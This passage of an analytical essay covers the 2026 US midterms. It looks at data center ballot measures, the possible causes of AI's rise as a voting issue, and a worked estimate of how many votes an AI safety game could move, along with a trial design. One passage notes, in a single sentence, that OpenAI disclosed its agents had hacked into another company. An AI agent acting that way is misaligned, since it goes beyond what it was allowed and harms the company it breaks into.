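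The side that wanted restrictions won all but one of the 41 contests in this count. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centers. Reason also counts 41 contests but says the opponents of data centers lost two. Another tracker, Data Centers on the Ballot, found that 33 restrictive measures had passed or were leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. The trackers evidently didn't all count the same measures, but in each count the side that wanted restrictions won far more contests than it lost.

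Such votes probably take place where someone has proposed a data center or residents have already organised against one, so the results can't show how the whole country would vote. But they are consistent with the national polls. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and CBS News found majorities against one in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined.

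#### Bills, water and land

Most people object to data centers for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports what Americans worried about most in September:

| Concern about data centers | Share |
|---|---|
| They will use too much energy and raise utility bills | 44% |
| They will use up scarce water | 38% |
| They will make electricity less reliable | 29% |
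| Officials approve them in secret, with too little say for residents | 24% |

An earlier test of arguments also suggests that money mattered a great deal. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues tested two replies to a case for building more data centers based on jobs and competition with China. A proposal to keep building but make technology companies pay their fair share and protect consumers and the environment beat that case by 44 points, while a proposal to slow or stop construction won by only four. Opinion had hardened by September, when most people wanted a slowdown or a halt. But in Navigator's poll after the election, the position that won by 50 points still called for guardrails to keep data centers from raising energy costs.

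None of the restrictions the Free Press Journal describes requires a developer to test an AI system, let outsiders inspect it or pay for the harm it causes. A town that bans a data center mainly changes where companies put their computers. Analysts cited by the Free Press Journal think some projects might move to other states, and the Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centers in Malaysia. If enough places refused, computing power could become scarce enough to slow AI development. Some safety campaigners would welcome that, but a resident who votes to protect the local water supply hasn't endorsed slowing AI development.

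People's views of data centers are related to their views of AI. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose a local data center, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one. Nazzaro and Frazin point out that data centers are one of the few parts of AI development that people can see. People who fear for their jobs or distrust AI companies can express that by voting against a data center, though they can't vote on AI models themselves. Some of the votes against data centers were probably cast for these reasons, but no published result shows how many.

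### Candidates and money

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom critics attacked for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt construction and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Reuters, cited by the Free Press Journal, reports that Democrats who supported a moratorium also won the governorship of Georgia. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

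Yao's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the exit polls. Democrats would probably have done well even without any data center proposals. About two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of them voted for a Democrat in their House race, according to Boak and colleagues. In Texas, about three-quarters of voters who had suffered severe hardship from inflation supported the Democratic Senate candidate.

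Campaign advertising doesn't support Yao either. *Reason* cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before election day, campaign staff from both parties told the *New York Post* that such messages were performing poorly. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult districts may have chosen the issue because it appealed to Republicans, in which case they would have done worse whatever they advertised.

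Supporters of faster AI development also spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but aren't allowed to coordinate with candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they struggled to turn that spending into victories. This doesn't show that voters rejected their views on AI, since a committee can also lose because it backed weak candidates, or Republicans in a good year for Democrats.

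An effect of AI policy on votes is easier to detect in primaries, such as the one Bores entered in Manhattan, than in general elections, because party loyalty can't decide a primary. But the result of a single race also depends on who is running and on their records and endorsements, so a researcher would need to compare many such primaries to find out how much AI policy contributed.

### Why AI gained importance

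AI's rise as a priority could have at least five causes: electricity bills, fear for jobs, party campaigning, news of AI security incidents, and outreach by people who worry about AI safety. These could all have contributed.

#### Electricity bills

Electricity prices explain the anger at data centers well. Boudreau reports that opposition to a local data center rose from 32% in December to 58% in September, and strong opposition from 17% to 36%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year. The anger began early. After state elections in November 2025, Fortune (2025) suggested that the issue had resonated with voters, although it had no exit polls to confirm this.

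Prices explain less of why people called AI itself a priority. In October, Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI from a list that included higher energy costs. Safety and security came first with 44%, followed by the economy and society with 35% each. Energy costs weren't among the top three. People seem to blame data centers for their bills but have other worries about AI itself.

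#### Fear for jobs

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. He also mentioned energy prices and the power of large technology companies. Navigator's October poll gives some support to the jobs explanation. Among people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the economy, 49% were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who felt confident.

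However, people with money worries may be more anxious about many things, and the poll measured their feelings only in October. The rise came mostly after August, so fear for jobs could explain it only if that fear grew at about the same time.

#### Party campaigning

By September, the share of people who called AI a priority had already more than doubled. Yet only 19% told Navigator that Trump and Republicans in Congress were focused on AI, and 13% said so of Democrats in Congress. Candidates talk about an issue more as an election approaches, which may make voters think it more important, but that may not explain this rise.

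Politicians also followed public opinion. In 2025 Abbott said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but after the public turned against data centers, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for them. He had good reason to, because Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked leaders who supported building data centers in their area, while 8% liked such leaders. AI safety campaigners could learn from this that a change in public opinion can change politicians' positions before anyone votes.

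State results also give little sign that local campaigning was the main cause. The Cato Institute reports that 57% of voters in Texas, 55% in Ohio and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Leading Democrats in Texas and Ohio had made data centers central to their campaigns. If such campaigns had created the issue, the gap with Mississippi would probably be larger, unless candidates there had campaigned on it just as much.

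#### News of security incidents

The summer's news fits the timing of the increase better than the slower changes do. The share of people calling AI a priority rose by four points in the eight months to August and by ten in the next two, after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked into another company. The category of concern that people chose most often in October also included cyberattacks.

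That category combines cyberattacks and scams with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so it can't show how many people feared loss of control. The incidents may also have reminded people of a danger they already believed in. The share of voters who said AI could get out of control had hardly changed in a year, so the news could have made AI more salient without making many more people afraid of it. But the election campaign was also building up in those two months, so timing alone can't show whether the incidents made AI more salient.

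#### Outreach

There is no direct evidence that games, talks or essays caused the rise. No known survey shows how many voters had come across any of them before the election. Campaigners had been making games about AI risk since at least 2018, and a slow, steady effort doesn't easily explain a jump in two months. Outreach could still have had an indirect effect. For example, a journalist who had read about loss of control might have given OpenAI's disclosure more space, and voters would have learned about it from the news.

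Most likely, electricity prices turned people against data centers, and the summer's incidents did much to make AI a priority. The evidence for the effect of the incidents is weaker, because it rests mostly on timing and on one broad category in a poll.

#### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that AI will become more important to some people than to others, or at one time rather than another. Researchers could test those predictions with comparisons like these:

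| Explanation | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Similar neighbouring towns with different power companies, only one of which has raised its prices |
| Fear for jobs | The same workers before and after their employer starts using AI to do their work |
| Party campaigning | Neighbouring counties in different television markets, only one of which carried advertisements about AI |
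| News of incidents | People interviewed in the days just before and just after a company discloses an incident |
| Outreach | Areas chosen by chance to receive games or talks, and areas that don't receive them |

Exit pollsters could also split the combined question, asking a random half of voters about AI and the other half about data centers. If 50% called data centers a crucial or major factor and only 25% said the same of AI, the combined question would mostly have measured anger about data centers. A follow-up asking people to say in their own words what worried them about AI would show how many mentioned loss of control unprompted.

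## How many votes a game could move

Even a game that rarely changes a vote could matter if enough people played it. Its total effect depends on how many people it reaches, what it costs to reach them, and how many drop out at each step before election day.

### Reach and cost

Developers of small games struggle to find players. One developer made an effective altruism game that drew about 1,000 players. In *How my view on using games for EA has changed*, the developer admits underestimating the effort and luck that marketing takes, and guesses that only about one game in 1,000 stands out. In a later forum thread, *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, the same developer can't justify the cost of a game about AI safety without a better concept.

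Video makers have shared more figures. Chen and Abramovitch estimated how much attention a dollar buys in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025). They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched, which they assumed was 33% unless the creator gave them better data. They compared the total with the cost of the videos, including the value of the creators' time. They then weighted the minutes by how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message, and how much they themselves agreed with that message.

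Good channels scored between 150 and 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for a training programme, gives about 120 minutes before any weighting. Both figures look high beside other ways of buying attention:

| What the money pays for | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, weighted (Chen and Abramovitch) | 150 to 300 |
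| AI safety videos, unweighted (Mox) | About 120 |
| Paying people the average world income to watch | 10 |
| Promoting existing videos on YouTube | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

The last three figures leave out the cost of making the video. The weights are also a poor guide to votes, because they partly reflect how much viewers may contribute to AI safety, and a future researcher still has only one vote. Robert Miles, probably the best-known maker of AI safety videos, had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 per dollar. His audience got a high weight partly because a few people credited his videos with leading them to careers in AI safety.

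One creator also disputed some of the data, saying that their score should have been 389, not 18. They said that viewers watch about 12% of the creator's most popular podcasts, and that some podcasts on the list had bought views through advertising.

A game has to reach a lot of people to compete with these videos. Suppose two people spend 18 months making one, as the designer of *Humans vs AGI* proposed, and their time is worth $100,000 a year each. The game would cost $300,000, which would buy 36 million minutes of video watching at 120 minutes per dollar. A 20-minute game would need 1.8 million complete plays to match that. A minute of play may teach more than a minute of video, but there is no good evidence yet that it does for AI safety.

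### Who finds the games

The people most likely to hear about an AI safety game are those who already follow the subject. Nick announced his game on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular topic, and one of the first commenters had been hoping someone would make a more realistic Universal Paperclips. *AI Lab browser idle game about training AI models* describes another game, whose maker wanted players to feel the temptation to cut corners on safety. It was announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already know the argument.

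This kind of self-selection leaves fewer players to persuade. If 80% of the public supports mandatory testing and a game wins over a quarter of the players who don't, support among players who are a cross-section of the public would rise by five percentage points. If 96% of players already supported testing, it would rise by only one point.

Interested players may be more likely to finish the game and to care about AI on election day, which would make up for part of the loss. But a campaigner would change more votes by getting the game mentioned on a cooking or football website than on another AI forum.

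### An estimate with assumed values

The number of votes can be written as a product:

votes = players × share eligible to vote × share finishing × change in policy support × share of the change that lasts × share who vote on the issue × turnout

Every value in this table is an assumption, including the million players:

| Factor | Assumed value | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
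| Share eligible to vote in the US | 0.6 | 600,000 |
| Share finishing the game | 0.3 | 180,000 |
| Change in support for a policy, such as mandatory testing | 0.05 | 9,000 |
| Share of the change that lasts until the election | 0.5 | 4,500 |
| Share who vote on the issue | 0.2 | 900 |
| Turnout | 0.5 | 450 |

The result is 450 votes, about one for each of the 435 US House districts. About 124.3 million Americans voted in 2026, according to a preliminary estimate cited by the League of Women Voters (2026), so the game would account for roughly one ballot in 276,000. If it cost $300,000 to make, each vote would cost about $670. With 10,000 players instead of a million, it would gain four or five votes at about $67,000 each.

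Turnout is the only factor with good direct evidence. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* figure that 49% of eligible Americans voted. Henderson's *Young, diverse voters showed up to vote as older voters stayed home* reports turnout ranging from 33% in West Virginia to more than 63% in Maine, Minnesota and Michigan. Applying the low or high figure to the whole country would give about 300 or 570 votes, respectively.

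Other factors are much less certain. In trials of lessons on misinformation and climate change, the results after a month ranged from no clear effect to about three-quarters of the original effect. The share of people who vote on the issue is even less certain. In one poll, only 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues, but Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor.

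The next table changes one weak assumption at a time and then all four together:

| Factor | Low value | Votes | High value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share finishing | 0.1 | 150 | 0.5 | 750 |
| Change in policy support | 0.01 | 90 | 0.10 | 900 |
| Share of the change that lasts | 0.1 | 90 | 0.8 | 720 |
| Share who vote on the issue | 0.05 | 113 | 0.4 | 900 |
| All four | as above | 1 or 2 | as above | 4,800 |

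The highest total is 3,200 times the lowest, although no single factor varies more than tenfold. That range is too wide for 450 to be a forecast. But even 4,800 votes would be only about 11 per district, and that assumes a million players.

The original assumptions imply that the game gains one vote for every 400 eligible people who finish it. Campaign experiments provide a rough check on this rate. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaign contact shortly before a general election gains one vote for every 800 people contacted. If finishing the game had the same effect, the total would fall to 225 votes.

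The product also includes players who already planned to vote for the candidate who promises testing. If they made up half of the 450, the game changed only 225 votes.

### Close races and local measures

A few hundred votes can decide a seat in Congress. In Minnesota's 1st district, Jake Johnson led Brad Finstad by 317 votes after a hand recount of more than 325,000 ballots, according to FOX 9's *Jake Johnson continues to lead in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District* (2026). National Law Review's *Recounts, Concessions, and a Different Delegation* reports that Raymond Smith won North Carolina's 3rd district by 258 votes. Each voter who switches between the two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so 159 voters switching from Johnson to Finstad would have reversed the result in Minnesota.

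Under the original assumptions, though, gaining 159 votes would take about 353,000 players in that one district, more than the number of people who voted there. With the high value for all four weak factors, it would take about 33,000. A designer would also have had little reason to choose that district in advance, because Finstad had won it by 17 points two years earlier.

A game could have more effect on a local ballot measure. Suppose a city votes on whether to require safety tests for the AI systems its government buys, and 10,000 eligible residents play a game about testing. Everyone who votes on the measure votes on the issue, so that factor rises from 0.2 to 1. With the other assumptions unchanged, the game would gain about 38 votes, all in one contest. The same number of players scattered around the country and the world would yield four or five votes, spread over hundreds of races.

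Still, 38 votes matter only if the result is close, and most data center measures in November 2026 were not decided by close votes. In Ohio, 80% of voters in Trenton approved a ban on large data centers and 87% of voters in Perry approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* reports that the measure in Harwood, North Dakota, failed by about 325 votes to 105. It needed 111 no voters to switch sides. If all 430 voters had started a game about the measure beforehand, about three would have switched, given the assumed rates of finishing the game, being persuaded and staying persuaded. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had urged people to vote no, and they probably had far more influence than the game would have had.

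### Effects outside the product

The estimate covers only players who change their own vote. Some of them will also talk to friends who never play the game, and a few may go further and organise a petition. In Harwood, Michael Swartz's group needed 40 signatures to put its measure on the ballot and gathered 91 in three days, according to Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres*. Although the Harwood petition led to a defeat, a game that inspired one person to organise a similar petition could have more political effect through it than through the estimated 450 votes.

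Players might also contact their legislators. A member of Congress who hears from 50 constituents about testing may pay attention, particularly if nobody has written to oppose it. No one knows how many letters a game would produce or how they would affect a legislator, so any estimate would be a guess.

A game could also affect whether people vote at all, which the product treats as fixed. The data scientist Lenny Bronner, quoted by Henderson, studied 13 states and estimated that 75% of the Democrats' gains in 2026 came from differences in turnout and about 20% from Republicans switching sides. Persuading a nonvoter to vote adds one vote to a candidate's lead, compared with two for persuading an opponent's voter to switch. A game might also reduce turnout if players decide that catastrophe is inevitable and stay at home.

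A game can also turn some players against testing. The assumed five-point rise is a net figure, and it could consist of 8% of players who come to support testing and 3% who come to oppose it. If both groups were equally likely to vote on the issue, the net gain would still be 450 votes. But if the new opponents were software developers who fear for their jobs and were twice as likely as the new supporters to vote on it, the game would add 720 votes for testing and 540 against, a net gain of only 180.

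### What a charity's game may say

Many of the organisations that might pay for a game are charities, and US tax law limits what they can tell voters. The IRS fact sheet *Election Year Activities and the Prohibition on Political Campaign Intervention* explains that 501(c)(3) charities may educate voters and encourage them to vote, but may not favour or oppose any candidate for public office. They also may not pass on material by others that does so.

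A charity's game can therefore explain what a safety audit is and why companies might skip one, but it can't tell Ruth to vote for Baker, even if Baker is the only candidate who supports audits. Leaving out Baker's name may not be enough. An older IRS page, *The Restriction of Political Campaign Intervention by Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Organizations*, also forbids biased voter education that has the effect of favouring a candidate or a group of candidates. A charity would be taking a risk if it released a game in October in which a politician who looks and talks like Adams causes a catastrophe.

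The penalties for a charity can include losing its tax exemption. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* describes a tax of 10% on the money spent, plus another 100% if the charity doesn't correct the violation in time. For a $50,000 game, the first tax would be $5,000 and the second $50,000.

The rule reduces the vote estimate mainly by lowering the share of players who vote on the issue, because many won't look up where the candidates stand. The ban covers candidates, not ballot measures, so a charity has more freedom to argue for a measure, although separate limits on lobbying may apply.

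### A trial of the whole claim

A trial of the campaigners' claim would have to measure both understanding and votes, and could work like this:

1. Several months before an election, researchers invite registered voters to answer surveys on many subjects, including AI.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person to one of three invitations: an AI safety game, a text with the same content, or an unrelated game.
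3. The researchers don't pay anyone to finish. They record who opens, starts and completes each activity.
4. A month later, everyone takes a test of what audits and testing rules involve, in a survey with no visible link to the game. For some people, this is the first test.
5. After the election, the researchers ask people how they voted and use public records to check whether they voted at all.
6. The researchers compare everyone invited to one activity with everyone invited to another, whether or not they took part, which keeps self-selection out of the comparison.

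#### How many people it would need

Suppose 50% of the comparison group votes for the candidate who supports testing, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 52%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference by chance when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.52. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 people per group.

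That sample size assumes everyone invited plays the game. If only 30% do, and the game has no effect on the rest, a two-point effect among players becomes a 0.6-point difference between the groups. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it rises by a factor of (1 / 0.3)², or about 11, to roughly 109,000 per group.

Researchers could invite far fewer people if they advertised only "a short game" and assigned the AI game or the unrelated one when someone clicked. They would then compare only people who had started one of the two games. If 30% accepted, they would need to invite about 33,000 people per group to get 9,800 players. But they would no longer learn whether a game about AI attracts more people than a text, which is the advantage Nick claims for games.

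Comparing the game with the text is harder than comparing the game with nothing. If the text raised the vote by one percentage point and the game raised it by two, the researchers would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the difference, even if everyone took part.

A two-point effect is also far larger than the estimate of 450 votes implies. Under that estimate's assumptions, the game changes the choice of 0.15% of the voters who start it (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2). Detecting a difference that small would take about 1.7 million players per group. A trial with 9,800 per group could find a large effect or show that one is unlikely, but it couldn't distinguish 450 votes per million players from none.

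A test of understanding needs far fewer people than a test of votes. If the game raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, about the advantage that educational games have over other teaching, 175 people per group would be enough. If only 30% of those invited played, each group would need about 1,900. A charity that can't afford to measure votes could still test whether players know what an audit is a month after the game.
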